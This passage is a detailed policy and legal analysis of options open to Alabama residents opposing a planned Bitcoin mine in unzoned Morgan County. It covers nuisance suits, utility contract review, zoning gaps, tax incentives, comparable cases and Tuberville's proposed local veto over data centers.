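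VoltCore also falls outside the new rules because it buys power from Joe Wheeler, an electric cooperative. The Alabama Public Service Commission's *GENERIC PROCEEDING TO ESTABLISH A PROCESS FOR CONSIDERATION OF CONTRACTS* (2026) concerns contracts between large data centers and Alabama Power, the state's largest electric utility. The commission does not set rates for cooperatives like Joe Wheeler, whose retail rates TVA oversees. The new rules would therefore be unlikely to apply while Joe Wheeler supplied the mine, even if VoltCore tripled its load.

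A 50-megawatt mine in Alabama Power's area would get some state review under an older system called Rate FCR. The Public Service Commission uses it for contracts with commercial and industrial customers of at least one megawatt, according to Alabama Daily News' *Public Service Commission opens public comment*. Until July, the commission had only 10 days to review each contract. The review covers prices and contract terms, not the choice of site.

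The new rules have changed how the commission handles the largest contracts. In July it proposed a 60-day review, after which a contract would take effect unless the commission had disapproved it. In the meantime, Alabama Power agreed to allow 45 days for contracts under the old system and to send complete copies to the state attorney general, according to its *How are data center agreements reviewed*. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group critical of utilities, said the utility later proposed keeping a 45-day limit with no vote required. News From The States reported that the attorney general's office wanted commissioners to vote on large contracts in public.

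The attorney general's office did not get that requirement. In early October, Pillion (2026) reported in *Alabama Sets Stricter Data Center Rules. But There’s a Loophole* that the new rules required more disclosure but still let large projects through without a vote. Later that month, Pillion (2026) reported in *Alabama’s New Data Center Rules Still Leave Customers in the Dark* that nearly all observers regarded the policies as an improvement. Monika Gerhart, of a renewable energy trade group, objected that "the numbers that matter most are still secret."

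The public copies of Alabama Power's contracts leave out some prices and contract lengths. The company argues that publishing them would weaken its position in future negotiations, and that the commission and attorney general can check the full versions. Customers cannot repeat the calculations themselves, so they must trust the officials' review.

Joe Wheeler's customers have a similar interest in VoltCore's contract. If the cooperative spent millions of dollars on a line and the mine soon closed, its other customers could end up paying for the unused equipment. Alabama Power says its large contracts include minimum bills, minimum terms, upfront payments and collateral (money or property that a customer loses if it fails to pay). Joe Wheeler could demand the same from VoltCore without a new state law. Those terms would be especially useful with a Bitcoin mine, whose income can fall quickly.

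The total load of a small Nebraska utility, Stanton County's power district, nearly tripled after Jigowatt arrived, Flatwater Free Press reported. Such growth can spread a utility's fixed costs over more sales and hold down everyone's bills, as long as the mine stays open and pays its share. A contract that covers the cost of an early closure would support VoltCore's promise about local power bills better than another assurance to the neighbors.

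### Ypsilanti Township tries to stop the wires

A government that cannot stop a building might try to stop the electrical equipment that serves it. On August 18, the board of Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, unanimously adopted a 180-day moratorium on "major electric utility infrastructure", according to 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium*. The board wanted to delay a $1.2 billion data center that the University of Michigan was planning with Los Alamos National Laboratory, partly for nuclear weapons research.

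The project needs new electrical substations. The board asked the power companies to use the 180-day pause to study noise and the effects on existing customers. The board's measure covers infrastructure for several kinds of heavy electricity users, including industrial facilities, so similar wording could include a Bitcoin mine. If the pause runs from the vote, it ends in mid-February 2027.

The township had good reason to focus on the power supply. Michigan's public universities have a special status under the state constitution that generally protects their educational projects from local zoning, but a power company building a substation on private land does not have that status. As in Morgan County, local officials oppose a building they may have no power to forbid.

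Michigan gives its local governments a power that Morgan County lacks. Article VII, Section 29 of the Michigan Constitution requires utilities to get consent from the county, township, city or village before they put wires, poles or pipes in its public roads, and it reserves "reasonable control" of the roads to those governments. Alabama's similar section covers only cities, towns and villages. Ypsilanti Township can also use zoning, which gives it another possible basis for pausing substations.

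The Michigan measure could still fail in court. A power company might already have the township's consent, or argue that its duty to serve customers and the state's utility rules override a local pause. The university might also sue. In April the township had adopted a 365-day moratorium on supplying water to data centers, and the university called it "discriminatory" and threatened legal action, 404 Media reported. A pause aimed at one unpopular project is easier to challenge than a general rule about substations, even if both use neutral language.

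In Morgan County, the same measure would face more basic problems. The commission could pause new work in its road right-of-way if it needed time to write safety rules. A long halt to electric lines alone would conflict with the right that Section 23-1-85 gives power companies. A halt to all utility work could delay repairs and connections for people who have nothing to do with the mine. The county could not use its road powers against a line that crossed only private land with the owners' permission. It would also have little chance of stopping TVA, because local governments generally cannot regulate a federal agency's work without permission from Congress.

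The commission could more realistically require every utility to file a complete plan before working beside a county road. The plan for VoltCore's power line would have to disclose the voltage, the exact route and the width of land needed, none of which the public knows. Neighbors could then see which properties the line would affect before construction began.

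## Nuisance suits and other remedies that need no zoning

The neighbors on Union Road can sue over a private nuisance without waiting for the county commission, whether or not the county has zoning. A private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with their use of their own land. Section 6-5-120 of the Alabama Code (2026) defines a nuisance as anything that "works hurt, inconvenience, or damage to another". Under the same section, an otherwise lawful act can still be a nuisance, so VoltCore could not defeat a suit just by showing that no rule forbids its mine.

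A neighbor would have to prove that the mine causes the interference and that it would bother an ordinary reasonable person, not just someone of "fastidious taste". People can easily disagree about whether a hum would bother an ordinary person. Myers reports in *Cherokee County residents were upset about crypto mines* that the hum of even the relatively unobtrusive mine at Marble, North Carolina, has disturbed residents Rebecca and Tom Lash since 2021.

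A public nuisance is one that harms everyone in an area, and usually only the state can sue over it. An individual can also sue by showing a kind of damage that the general public does not suffer. In Elmore County, Alabama, a district attorney acting for the state sued to stop a planned quarry as a public nuisance. Morgan County's commissioners have no authority to sue for the state, but state prosecutors might.

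In 1979, the Alabama Supreme Court upheld a private nuisance ruling from Morgan County that ordered a concrete plant to close within 60 days. The plant had been built beside a residential section of Hartselle, and 98 homeowners sued. Some said it sounded like "jackhammers" and covered their porches in white dust, while others had noticed no change. Chief Justice Torbert (1979), in *Morgan County Concrete Co. v. Tanner*, found enough credible evidence to support the order. The plant stood on a busy highway among other businesses. Union Road is much quieter, which should help its residents, because Torbert repeated an older rule that noise may be a nuisance in the country even if the same noise would not be one in a city.

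Hartselle had zoning, however, and the trial judge compared the plant's noise with that of the lighter industry the area was zoned for. A judge hearing a nuisance suit from Union Road would have no zoning to use as a benchmark.

### Suing before the mine opens

The Hartselle homeowners sued while the company was still grading the land, but the plant had been running for two and a half months by the trial, so the judge could rely on what people had heard and seen. Neighbors who want a ruling before a project is finished have to prove more. Under Section 6-5-125 of the Alabama Code (2026), a court may step in early only if the harm would be irreparable and is "not merely possible but to a reasonable degree certain".

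Thirty-one landowners met that test in an unzoned part of Shelby County, where William Parker had started digging a dirt racetrack. The nearest homes were about 100 to 150 feet away. An audiologist presented readings from an existing track, including 112.67 decibels in the bleachers, and Parker's expert admitted that he would not live in those homes. In *Parker v. Ashford*, Justice Houston (1995) upheld a permanent ban on the track because Parker could not reasonably have built and run it without creating a nuisance.

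Before *Parker*, the court had allowed early injunctions only against things that would be a nuisance anywhere, and few lawful businesses meet that test. Houston's opinion dropped that requirement. Justice Maddox dissented, arguing that the neighbors should have taken their complaint to zoning boards or similar authorities because courts are rarely equipped to decide land-use problems. Morgan County has no county zoning board.

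The Elmore County quarry case shows how much the evidence matters. Reuben Hall and 45 other property owners said blasting and rock crushing would ruin the peace of their community, but they offered no evidence of the specific injuries the noise would cause. In *Reuben D. Hall et al. v. North Montgomery Materials, LLC* (2008), the Alabama Court of Civil Appeals upheld the trial judge's rejection of that claim. It also said that a fall in property values alone does not justify an injunction.

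Their argument about the roads was much stronger. The quarry needed 100 to 120 truck trips a day on county roads as narrow as 17 feet, and a loaded truck weighed 88,000 pounds. Engineers on both sides agreed that the trucks would quickly wreck the roads. The appeals court concluded that these undisputed facts met the test for stopping a nuisance in advance.

Residents of Union Road have also described it as narrow and unfit for heavy trucks. But a Bitcoin mine needs most of its heavy deliveries during construction, unlike a quarry, which sends out loaded trucks for as long as it operates. VoltCore could also offer to strengthen the road or repair it afterward. Residents might therefore win conditions on construction traffic with this argument, but it is unlikely to keep the mine out permanently.

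### The evidence Union Road would need

Residents should measure the noise before construction starts, because they can't get a baseline afterward. Readings taken day and night for several weeks, on both decibel scales, would let them show later how much noise the mine added. They also need the distance from each house to the planned fans, which the coverage doesn't give.

An acoustic engineer could then measure the noise from a working mine with similar machines and estimate how loud VoltCore's mine would be at each house. The estimate would depend on the cooling system, the direction of the fans and any walls. VoltCore has not published those details, but the residents could demand them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant information.

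The mine would probably be much quieter than Parker's track. The judge in that case considered allowing the races with a limit of 50 to 60 decibels at the nearest properties, but decided the site was too close for this to work. VoltCore could argue that its mine would stay within that range. The residents could answer that Parker planned to race only on Friday nights from April to October, about 130 hours a year, while a mine can run for all 8,760 hours in a year.

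Residents suing today would need to show that harm is reasonably certain, which is hard because a mine with enough walls or liquid cooling might not bother anyone. A final design with loud fans close to bedrooms would make an early suit much stronger. Without such a design, residents would probably do better to collect evidence now and sue once the machines are running, even though a judge may then hesitate to close a business that has already spent millions.

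### Whom to sue and what a judge could order

The obvious defendants are the company that owns the plot and the company that will run the machines, which may be different. In *New Beginnings Covenant Ministries et al v. Stoned LLC et al* (2024), two churches in Belle Mina, in neighboring Limestone County, sued both the landowner and the operator of a limestone quarry. The case later expanded to include two more companies.

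Under Section 6-5-126 of the Alabama Code (2006), a new owner who lets a nuisance continue is responsible for it, but neighbors must ask that owner to stop before they sue. The plot on Union Road has already changed hands, so a written request to the current owner, with proof of delivery, would help residents show that they had asked. Residents may have trouble collecting damages if the owner is a company with few assets. A court order limiting the noise could be more useful, because the operator would have to obey it to keep earning money.

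Judges can award damages for past harm, restrict how a business operates, or close it. In *Daniels v. Chapuis*, the Alabama Supreme Court described closure as a drastic step for cases where nothing else would end the nuisance. Judges may also weigh the harm to each side. PastPaperHero's summary of *Baldwin v. McClendon*, a 1974 case, describes a conditional injunction against a lawful hog farm in a rural area.

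The Belle Mina case is the best recent guide to what neighbors could expect. The churches sued on December 9, 2024, before the quarry opened, and Judge Matthew Huggins scheduled a hearing for December 17 on their request for an early halt, according to Rocket City Now's *Belle Mina quarry debate heads back to court on Dec. 17*. The quarry was still blasting by early 2025. The churches and new co-plaintiffs made another request that October, and Huggins granted part of it on January 23, 2026.

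To get that temporary order, they had to show four things:

- They would suffer irreparable harm without it.
- Money or another ordinary legal remedy would not be enough.
- They had a reasonable chance of winning the case.
- The burden on the quarry would not unreasonably outweigh the benefit to them.

Huggins thought money could partly make up for the dust by paying for cleaning and painting, but could not make up for noise and bright lights at night, according to a law firm's summary of the ruling (Ortiz, 2026). He rejected the claims about vibration and sinkholes. Inside Climate News' *'Relief from the Nightmare'* reports that he also found the health complaints insufficiently documented. Keeping medical records could therefore help people on Union Road who expect to blame a mine for headaches or lost sleep.

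Huggins halted the quarry until it moved its rock crusher at least 1,200 feet from the plaintiffs' properties, and barred loud operations between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. According to Inside Climate News, he thought the public nuisance claim had a reasonable chance of success, but according to Ortiz's more detailed account, he thought this only of the private nuisance claim.

A similar night order would stop a Bitcoin mine for 10 hours a day. VoltCore's mine would lose about $20,000 of its estimated $47,000 in daily income at early December's prices, though it would also use less electricity. A noise limit would probably suit both sides better, because the company could keep mining at night if it paid for quieter equipment.

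Suing also carries risks. One of the companies behind the quarry filed a $1.6 million lawsuit in Indiana against two of the churches and a resident, arguing that their public opposition had hurt its business. A judge there dismissed the case in November 2025, but the defendants first had to deal with a lawsuit in another state.

### The mine that closed in Limestone, Tennessee

The best-known case of neighbors getting rid of a Bitcoin mine is in Limestone, in Washington County, Tennessee. Red Dog Technologies, a subsidiary of the mining company GRIID, ran a 25-megawatt mine there on land leased from BrightRidge, the local electric utility. The county commission had rezoned the land in February 2020. After the mine opened, neighbors complained about the constant fan noise, and Kent Harris, a commissioner who had voted for the project, told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "I have never regretted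 a vote like this one."

The county sued Red Dog and BrightRidge in November 2021. Red Dog argued that it provided a service similar to a public utility's, which would have fit the site's zoning. The judge, Chancellor John Rambo, disagreed in 2022. He said "they are a user" rather than a provider of facilities to transmit data, according to The Block's *After noise complaints, Tennessee judge rules that a bitcoin mine violates zoning*. He allowed an appeal.

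BrightRidge announced that commissioners agreed on June 9, 2022, to a deal that let the mine stay open while the company prepared a new site in an industrial park. Finbold reported that the old mine would have to close within six months of the first machines starting up at the new site, and by the end of 2024 at the latest. Noise above 60 decibels from the new site would bring penalties.

On the day commissioners approved the deal, GRIID received a letter from a creditor claiming that the company had defaulted, according to WJHL's *Bitcoin miner facing financial woes as Limestone lawsuit settlement still incomplete*. The commission approved a different settlement on October 30, 2023. The Energy Mag's *GRIID to Extend Tennessee Bitcoin Mining Site to March 2026* (2023) reported that Red Dog would pay the county $12,500 and could keep the mine running until March 28, 2026, almost 15 months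 past the earlier deadline.

CleanSpark, a much larger miner, later bought GRIID, but the closing date still applied. The mine stopped on March 28, according to *Feeling Good Was Good Enough For Me... and My Bobby Magee* (2026), a blog post that relied on the local television station WCYB. The company then had 120 days to remove its equipment. Commissioners have since voted 13 to 2 to ban new data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, through June 30, 2027, according to SuperTalk 92.9's *Washington County TN approves 1 year moratorium on data centers*.

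In the Tennessee case, the county was the plaintiff that won the ruling and negotiated the mine's closure, and the ruling rested on zoning. Morgan County could not bring the same case against VoltCore because it has no zoning rule for the company to break. The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Shutters 25MW Tennessee Bitcoin Mine Tied to GRIID Noise Dispute* (2026) attributed the original lawsuits to residents, which makes the Tennessee case look like a successful nuisance suit.

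Other parts of the Tennessee case could apply near Somerville. Neighbors with a strong nuisance claim could also negotiate a closing date or a noise limit and insist that it bind anyone who bought the mine. They would need patience, though, as people in Limestone lived with the noise for about five years even with a county government and a favorable ruling on their side.

The lawsuit over MARA's mine near Granbury, Texas, is a closer match for Union Road because it is a private nuisance claim. A residents' group sued in 2024 over the round-the-clock noise, according to *Granbury Residents Sue Local Bitcoin Mine Over Health-Threatening Noise Pollution* by Earthjustice, which represents the group. Earthjustice's *Granbury Residents Demand Answers from MARA's Bitcoin Mine* reports that the court later refused to dismiss the case and that the group asked it to make MARA hand over information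 about the noise. The residents have shown that a court will hear such a claim, but they have not yet won a reduction in the noise, and no final ruling or settlement is known.

### Deed restrictions and state permits

A deed restriction is a private limit on how an owner may use a piece of land, and it can bind later owners. If an old restriction allowed only houses or farming on the 15 acres, the people entitled to enforce it could ask a court to stop the mine before construction, which would be much simpler than proving a future nuisance. A search of the county's land records would show whether such a restriction exists. Neighbors can't add one to VoltCore's land without the owner's agreement, but they could restrict their own land to keep a second mine from opening there.

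State environmental permits cover narrower problems. A developer in Alabama generally needs a stormwater permit to disturb an acre or more of land, so a 10-acre mine would need one. The permit requires the developer to control muddy runoff, which could help residents who worry about the Stringer Watershed, and the filing might be the first public sign that construction is close. But the state's environmental agency does not use that permit to regulate a site's distance from houses or its fan noise. In Belle Mina, the agency issued the quarry's water and air permits on November 6, 2024, and the companies began clearing land the same day.

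A permit does not protect its holder from a nuisance suit. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Borland v. Sanders Lead Co* (1985) summarizes a 1979 ruling that a lead smelter could owe its neighbors damages even though it complied with state pollution law. A permit can still help a developer before construction. In the Elmore County case, the appeals court found fears of air and water pollution too uncertain to justify an injunction, partly because of state supervision.

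### Negotiated agreements

An agreement can cover noise and roads without proof that the mine would be a nuisance. The Belle Mina quarry dispute ended this way in June, after mediation in April. *Alabama Limestone Quarry Settles Lawsuit Over Dust, Noise* (Pillion, 2026) reported that the quarry must stop operating at night and on Sundays. The two sides' *Joint Motion for Entry of Consent Order* (2026) asks the judge to turn their terms into a court order. The quarry would build a new entrance with turn lanes, pave two of its internal roads and replace most beeping alarms with quieter ones. Neighbors who found a violation would have to give the quarry ten days to fix it or commit to a plan before going back to court.

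The terms would also bind anyone who bought the quarry. A similar provision would be useful on Union Road, where the ownership keeps changing. In return, the plaintiffs agreed that the quarry would not be a nuisance as long as it substantially complied with the terms. Only three churches would stay on to enforce the order. The order's term for them, "Stay-In-Place Plaintiffs", suggests that the fourth church and the three households planned to move.

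The proposed order contains no decibel limit. A quarry's neighbors can get quiet nights by limiting its hours, but a Bitcoin miner would resist closing every night. An agreement with VoltCore would therefore need a decibel limit, independent monitoring paid for by the company, and a penalty large enough to deter violations.

The county could negotiate separately over Union Road. In Elmore County, the quarry company offered free material to widen the road's shoulders and matching money for any grant the county won. Elmore County applied for a state grant to rebuild the road. Some residents opposed the application because they didn't want to subsidize the quarry, and the state board turned it down. The company then argued in court that people who had fought the repairs should not be able to complain about the road, but the appeals court found that the road evidence met the test for a nuisance.

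Before construction, the neighbors' best leverage probably lies with the four landowners whose easements VoltCore wanted for its power line. These landowners could offer to sign the easements in exchange for road repairs and enforceable noise limits. But they would then be helping to connect a mine they have so far refused to help, and they would have much less leverage if Joe Wheeler Electric found another route.

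## Who should decide: property rights, local consent and state rules

The Morgan County Commission has no power to refuse the mine, so the neighbors are left to protect themselves through nuisance suits and private agreements. Alabama's legislators have known about this gap for decades and have mostly left it open. TechRadar's headline called it a "loophole in state zoning laws", and PCWPlus used the Hungarian word for loophole, but a loophole is a gap that lawmakers did not intend.

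ACCA, the association of the state's county commissions, was already seeking planning powers in 2001. A 2016 amendment gave counties more freedom but barred them from using it against private property. The legislature has granted zoning powers to several counties by name, and it could do the same for Morgan County.

Sonny Brasfield, ACCA's director, treats the result as the state's choice. He told Alabama Daily News that the state has taken the position that people in unincorporated areas should be able to use their land as they wish, "and that's a defensible position". He was describing the policy more than praising it, and added that as long as it lasts, "the county commission can't help these people".

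The legislature lets a county reject a landfill, and there is no sign that it ever considered whether to treat large Bitcoin mines the same way. The lack of any rule about mines may therefore be an oversight, and the word "loophole" fits it better than it fits the lack of county zoning, which is a policy.

### Tax breaks and a bill to protect mining

A 2025 bill in the Alabama Senate would have barred the state from limiting digital mining in any way, the Franklin Free Press reported. It did not pass, but most bills don't, so its failure is weak evidence of what the legislature wants.

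Tax law is better evidence. A data center project that invests at least $400 million and creates 20 jobs paying at least $40,000 a year can get both its sales and property taxes reduced for a set period. Only five states offer that combination, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama Senate sends bill to limit data center tax breaks to governor*. Alabama does not publish how much revenue it gives up.

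In 2026 the legislature made these terms less generous. Senator Andrew Jones sponsored SB265, and Representative Leigh Hulsey sponsored its House companion, HB399, which went to Governor Kay Ivey after a unanimous Senate vote. Alabama Legislature's *Jones Substitute to SB265* (2026) limits abatements to 20 years from January 1, 2027, down from a maximum of 30. The final House bill lets an operator earn the other ten years by paying for local improvements such as roads, water systems or schools. Data centers of 100 megawatts or more would also have to pay state sales tax on their purchases. The first draft would have ended state sales tax abatements once a project opened, starting in 2028, according to JD Supra's *2026 Alabama Legislative Update* (2026).

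Jones told the Senate that the incentives were "too good" but that he did not want to make Alabama uncompetitive. The debate was about how large the incentives should be and did not address whether a county could reject a data center.

VoltCore's mine probably would not qualify for the larger package. It might create 20 jobs, but reaching the $400 million threshold would take $8 million for each of its 50 megawatts, and an ordinary mine should cost far less. Digihost expected to spend $8 million per megawatt to turn its Columbiana mine into an AI center. If a later owner converted the Somerville site at that price, the project could just reach the threshold.

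These incentives weaken the defense that the current system simply leaves landowners alone, because the state subsidizes some of them.

### The owner's case

VoltCore's side could still make a serious argument from property rights. People may use their land for any lawful purpose that does not wrong others. The land near Union Road was unzoned when its owners, including the developer, bought it. If the mine harms its neighbors, they can sue. Officials who can forbid projects in advance will sometimes do so unfairly. On this view, the state should leave the owner free to build.

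Most of the neighbors would accept that owners have a general right to use their land. They would object that noise from the mine's fans carries beyond its 15 acres and limits how they can use their own property, for example by making it harder to sleep with the windows open. The owner can reply that nuisance law already deals with this conflict by forbidding only unreasonable interference.

The argument about buying land without zoning is strongest against people who knew the risk and perhaps paid less because of it. Some apparently did not know, since NBC Palm Springs reported in June that residents were alarmed to learn how few rules protected them. The developer also took a risk, because the legislature could have created county zoning at any time. Buying under one set of rules is a good reason to protect what an owner has already built, but not to keep the rules from ever changing.

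The claim that neighbors can sue is the weakest part of the argument. A suit is hard to win before a mine opens, and even the county's suit in Limestone, Tennessee, took years to end the noise. Residents also have to pay for a lawyer and a sound engineer.

The fear that officials will be unfair is harder to dismiss. A commission that can refuse a Bitcoin mine because people dislike it might also refuse a chicken farm, a mobile home park or an unpopular church. Many rural residents also value being free to build a workshop without asking permission. But written standards, such as a noise limit or a minimum distance from houses, would address the fear of unfair decisions without leaving the land unregulated.

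### The neighbors' case

The neighbors can argue that people who would be harmed by a decision should have a say in it. Those nearest the mine would hear its fans and share the road with its trucks, while most of the income would go to a company with no known ties to Somerville. Their say matters most before construction begins. The county commission is the elected body closest to them, so it should have the power to refuse the mine.

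VoltCore would dispute these harms, since it promised no noise pollution and no higher power bills. Nobody can tell whether it is right without a design. That uncertainty is a reason to require a noise study before construction, but not necessarily to refuse the project.

Neighbors can have a say in a project without being able to veto it. Nearly every new building bothers someone, so a county where any neighbor could block any project would get very little housing. Other people have interests too, such as a farmer hoping to sell land or customers whose electricity might cost less if a mine paid part of the fixed costs.

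The timing argument is much stronger. A developer can move fans cheaply on a drawing, but moving them after the mine opens costs far more, and by then residents may have lost months of sleep.

The neighbors' argument is weakest where it relies on elected officials. In September, the council in Brookwood, a town of about 2,500 people near Tuscaloosa, overrode organized opposition and rezoned a residential area for a $3.2 billion data center. Mayor Joe Barger had signed a nondisclosure agreement and did not say what the rezoning was for until the day of the vote, according to Marketplace's *The bipartisan fight against data centers in Alabama* (2026). The city then approved a $314.5 million tax break. Barger said residents had "trusted us and elected us".

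Brookwood had the power that Morgan County lacks, but the project there went ahead despite opposition. Morgan's commissioners voted unanimously for a moratorium, so they would probably have used that power to refuse VoltCore. But a later commission could decide that the county's need for tax revenue outweighed the noise for residents of one road.

Both arguments support writing rules before a developer arrives more strongly than they support voting on one unpopular project afterward. Owners would know what they could build, and neighbors' protection would not depend on who won the last election.

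### Power over a single industry

The legislature could give counties zoning power over data centers alone. ACCA's members unanimously rejected this idea at their annual convention in August. In their resolution, they asked instead for a "more comprehensive approach" to growth in unincorporated areas.

The two main reasons Brasfield gave were that power over just one industry would raise serious constitutional concerns and that counties did not want the work of enforcing it and defending it in court.

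The constitutional reason looks weaker. Brasfield did not name a provision, but he may have meant equal treatment. Under the federal Equal Protection Clause, a state can regulate one type of business differently if it has a rational reason, and constant noise and heavy electricity use would probably be enough. Alabama already treats landfills differently by letting counties reject them.

The practical reason is more persuasive. A county with no planners or zoning board would have to defend each refusal against a company with plenty of money for lawyers. It would also need a new law for each new industry. Brasfield said that before data centers, groups had wanted counties to have power over rock quarries and solar farms. Even with both powers, Morgan County would have had no power over a Bitcoin mine.

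The solar bills failed in the 2026 session. Senator Greg Albritton introduced SB358 on March 10 to let certain counties set zoning rules for solar farms, and the Senate postponed it indefinitely on April 7, according to LegiList's *SB 358* (2026). Construction Owners reported that Albritton meant the bill mainly for Baldwin County, where residents were fighting a solar project at Stockton, but wrote it more broadly because time in the session was short.

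A similar House bill, HB618, included penalties and an appeal process. The main objection, according to LegiPlex's *Alabama House Bill HB618* (2026), was that counties might write rules strict enough to block solar farms altogether. The bill cleared a committee on March 17, five days after its introduction, and went no further. HB617, a separate bill to prohibit new solar facilities for a year, left committee on April 1 and also stalled.

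LegiPlex's *Alabama 2026 Regular Session All Bills* (2026) shows that HB618 faced obstacles besides time. HB613, a bill on annexation by the city of Demopolis, was introduced and cleared committee on the same days as HB618, and it passed on April 9, four weeks after its introduction. Legislators usually defer to local members on a bill that affects one town, but they seem much warier of one that lets counties restrict an industry.

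A power to regulate a single industry would have worked on Union Road only if the law's definition of that industry covered the mine. A law that defines "data centers" as places that store customers' data might not cover it, because a Bitcoin mine mostly makes guesses and stores very little.

### Power over all land uses

General zoning power would avoid the problem of definitions, because a Bitcoin mine, a quarry and an asphalt plant would all face the same rule in a residential or farming district.

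A new law might still come too late. Alabama's regular session normally opens in March in the year after a governor's election. If a Morgan County bill then moved as quickly as the Demopolis one, it could pass by early April. Even if Morgan then worked as fast as Shelby County, which had a map ready and needed only two months, it would not have binding zoning until June 2027, about when its moratorium expires. A county starting from nothing would probably need at least 18 months, the time Somerville's council allowed itself.

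VoltCore could build while the commission wrote the rules. To prevent this, the new law could let the commission impose a temporary, enforceable moratorium on large industrial projects during that time.

Political opposition may be a bigger obstacle than the schedule. The Alabama Farmers Federation, a powerful group in Republican politics, has traditionally opposed moving power away from the state government, according to *Tommy Tuberville's data center plan* (Lyman, 2026). A bill that exempts farming, as Limestone's law largely does, might reduce the opposition. But ACCA is holding out for general powers and risks getting none.

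### Tuberville's promise of a veto

Tommy Tuberville, who won the governor's election on November 3, has promised communities something close to a veto. But he began the campaign, while a Republican U.S. senator, by promoting data centers. In July he told critics, "You can forget about doing away with it because it's coming", as Yaffee (2026) reported in *Tuberville defends building new data centers in Alabama*. He also suggested that China was influencing opponents.

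On September 1 he changed his emphasis, writing in a newspaper column that private property rights matter but "so do the rights of neighboring property owners", and that communities should be able to reject data centers. His campaign did not answer questions about how this would work, according to *Tommy Tuberville outlines new data center approach as opposition to facilities mounts* (Tinker, 2026). In his 21-page agenda of October 22, he repeated the promise with the words "if your community says no, my answer is no". In the same passage, quoted in *‘If your community says no, my answer is no’* (Yaffee, 2026), he also promised to end tax breaks for data centers.

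The Associated Press' *Republican Thomas Tuberville wins election for governor in Alabama* (2026) reported early on November 4 that Tuberville had defeated the Democrat, Doug Jones. Jones conceded later that day, according to Everett's *Governor-elect Tommy Tuberville accepts Doug Jones' delayed concession* (2026).

Tuberville has not said who speaks for a community. On Union Road, that could decide the outcome:

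- The Morgan County Commission would probably say no, judging by its unanimous moratorium.
- The Somerville council would probably say no too, but the plot is outside its limits.
- A countywide referendum would be harder to predict, because most voters live too far away to hear the mine.
- The nearest households would almost certainly refuse, but a law that gave them the final word could be unconstitutional.

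The U.S. Supreme Court has been suspicious of vetoes held by neighbors. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), it struck down a rule that let nearby owners block a home for elderly poor people, because the owners could withhold consent for selfish or arbitrary reasons. It had allowed a similar rule for billboards in 1917, since a city could ban billboards entirely as harmful. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), it let a city put zoning changes to a citywide vote. A decision by voters or their elected officials is therefore legally safer than a requirement that neighbors consent.

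Some places already let voters decide. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers, according to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026). Port Washington, Wisconsin, now requires a public vote before large projects can receive one kind of tax-funded support, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). A rule like this would affect VoltCore only if it asked for public money.

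A governor's support does not by itself give local officials a veto. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, ordered state agencies not to issue permits for data centers until the projects had all their local approvals. McGuireWoods, a law firm that advises developers, concluded that the order effectively gives communities a veto. If Tuberville copied it, the order would have almost no effect on Union Road, because VoltCore is not known to need any local approval. To give the county a veto, Alabama would need a law requiring the county's consent, like the one for landfills.

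Tuberville's promise on tax breaks has a similar weakness, because VoltCore may not need a tax break. When a project does get one, residents who oppose the project can at least fight the subsidy. In Lowndes County, commissioners voted 3–2 in October to give a 20-year abatement to Project Red Clay, a large data center that many residents oppose. *Lowndes County Commission sued over data center tax break* (Walter, 2026) reports that by November 6 the commissioners faced a second lawsuit over the abatement, which is worth $2.7 million.

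### Whether Alabama would need a constitutional amendment

Tinker wrote that giving counties more power could require a constitutional amendment. Lyman wrote in a commentary that it would, and that a public vote was unlikely before 2028.

Lyman's claim is too strong, at least for zoning, because the legislature has already given some counties zoning power through ordinary local acts. It could also pass an ordinary law requiring a county's consent to data centers, as it did for landfills.

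Only a constitutional amendment could grant home rule that later legislatures could not take back. Tuberville's plan to move data centers into the highest property tax class would probably need one too, because a 1978 amendment sets the classes. Utility property is taxed on 30% of its value, most business property on 20%, and farms and owner-occupied homes on 10%. The change would therefore raise a mine's property tax by about half, which might not be enough to make a developer go elsewhere.

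A 2026 bill would have amended the state constitution to let Covington County's commission pass ordinances on public health and the environmental effects of certain activities. LegiScan's *AL HB525* (2026) lists it as dead after March 3. The choice of an amendment does not prove that the county needed one, because the bill's sponsor may have wanted a power that would be hard to challenge in court.

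The difference matters for Tuberville's promise because the governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but has no formal part in an amendment. An amendment needs approval from three-fifths of each house and then from the voters.

### A statewide pause

Jones wanted to stop new data centers for a year while the state wrote protections, and to let counties and cities make their own rules. Ryan Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told Tinker that a pause could give communities more time to plan than Tuberville's proposal would. Lyman thought a veto would mean little without a pause, because developers could build before counties got the power to refuse them. This could happen on Union Road, where VoltCore already has its land.

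Alabama Daily News described Jones's plan as a moratorium on construction, which could stop the mine directly, but Knowles (2026), in *Garrett*, described it as a moratorium on new approvals. If that meant only local approvals, it would not affect the mine, which needs none. If it also included state permits, it could delay VoltCore by holding up the site's stormwater permit.

In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul stopped state permits for the largest data centers for up to a year. In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted new connections to the power grid until officials had finished an audit, according to McGuireWoods. Alabama would struggle to do the same in Morgan County because the regional grid there belongs to TVA, a federal utility.

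Most proposals also have a size threshold. The table combines a list from the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research group, with Troutman Pepper Locke's account of the federal bill. The figures for Maine and New York come from the South Dakota Legislature's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026).

| Proposed pause | Threshold | Would a 50-megawatt site be large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, H 5526 | 5 megawatts | Yes |
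| Maine, LD 307 | 20 megawatts | Yes |
| New York, S 10642 | 20 megawatts | Yes |
| Federal bill | 20 megawatts | Yes |
| Pennsylvania, HB 2533 | 25 megawatts | Yes |
| South Dakota, SB 232 | 50 megawatts | Only just, depending on the wording |
| Vermont, S 205 | 100 megawatts, AI only | No |
| Wisconsin, SB 1061 | 100 megawatts | No |

Few of these pauses have become law. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a freeze on new data centers on April 24, and the legislature failed to override her veto, although the Franklin Free Press reported in the spring that the state had imposed the freeze.

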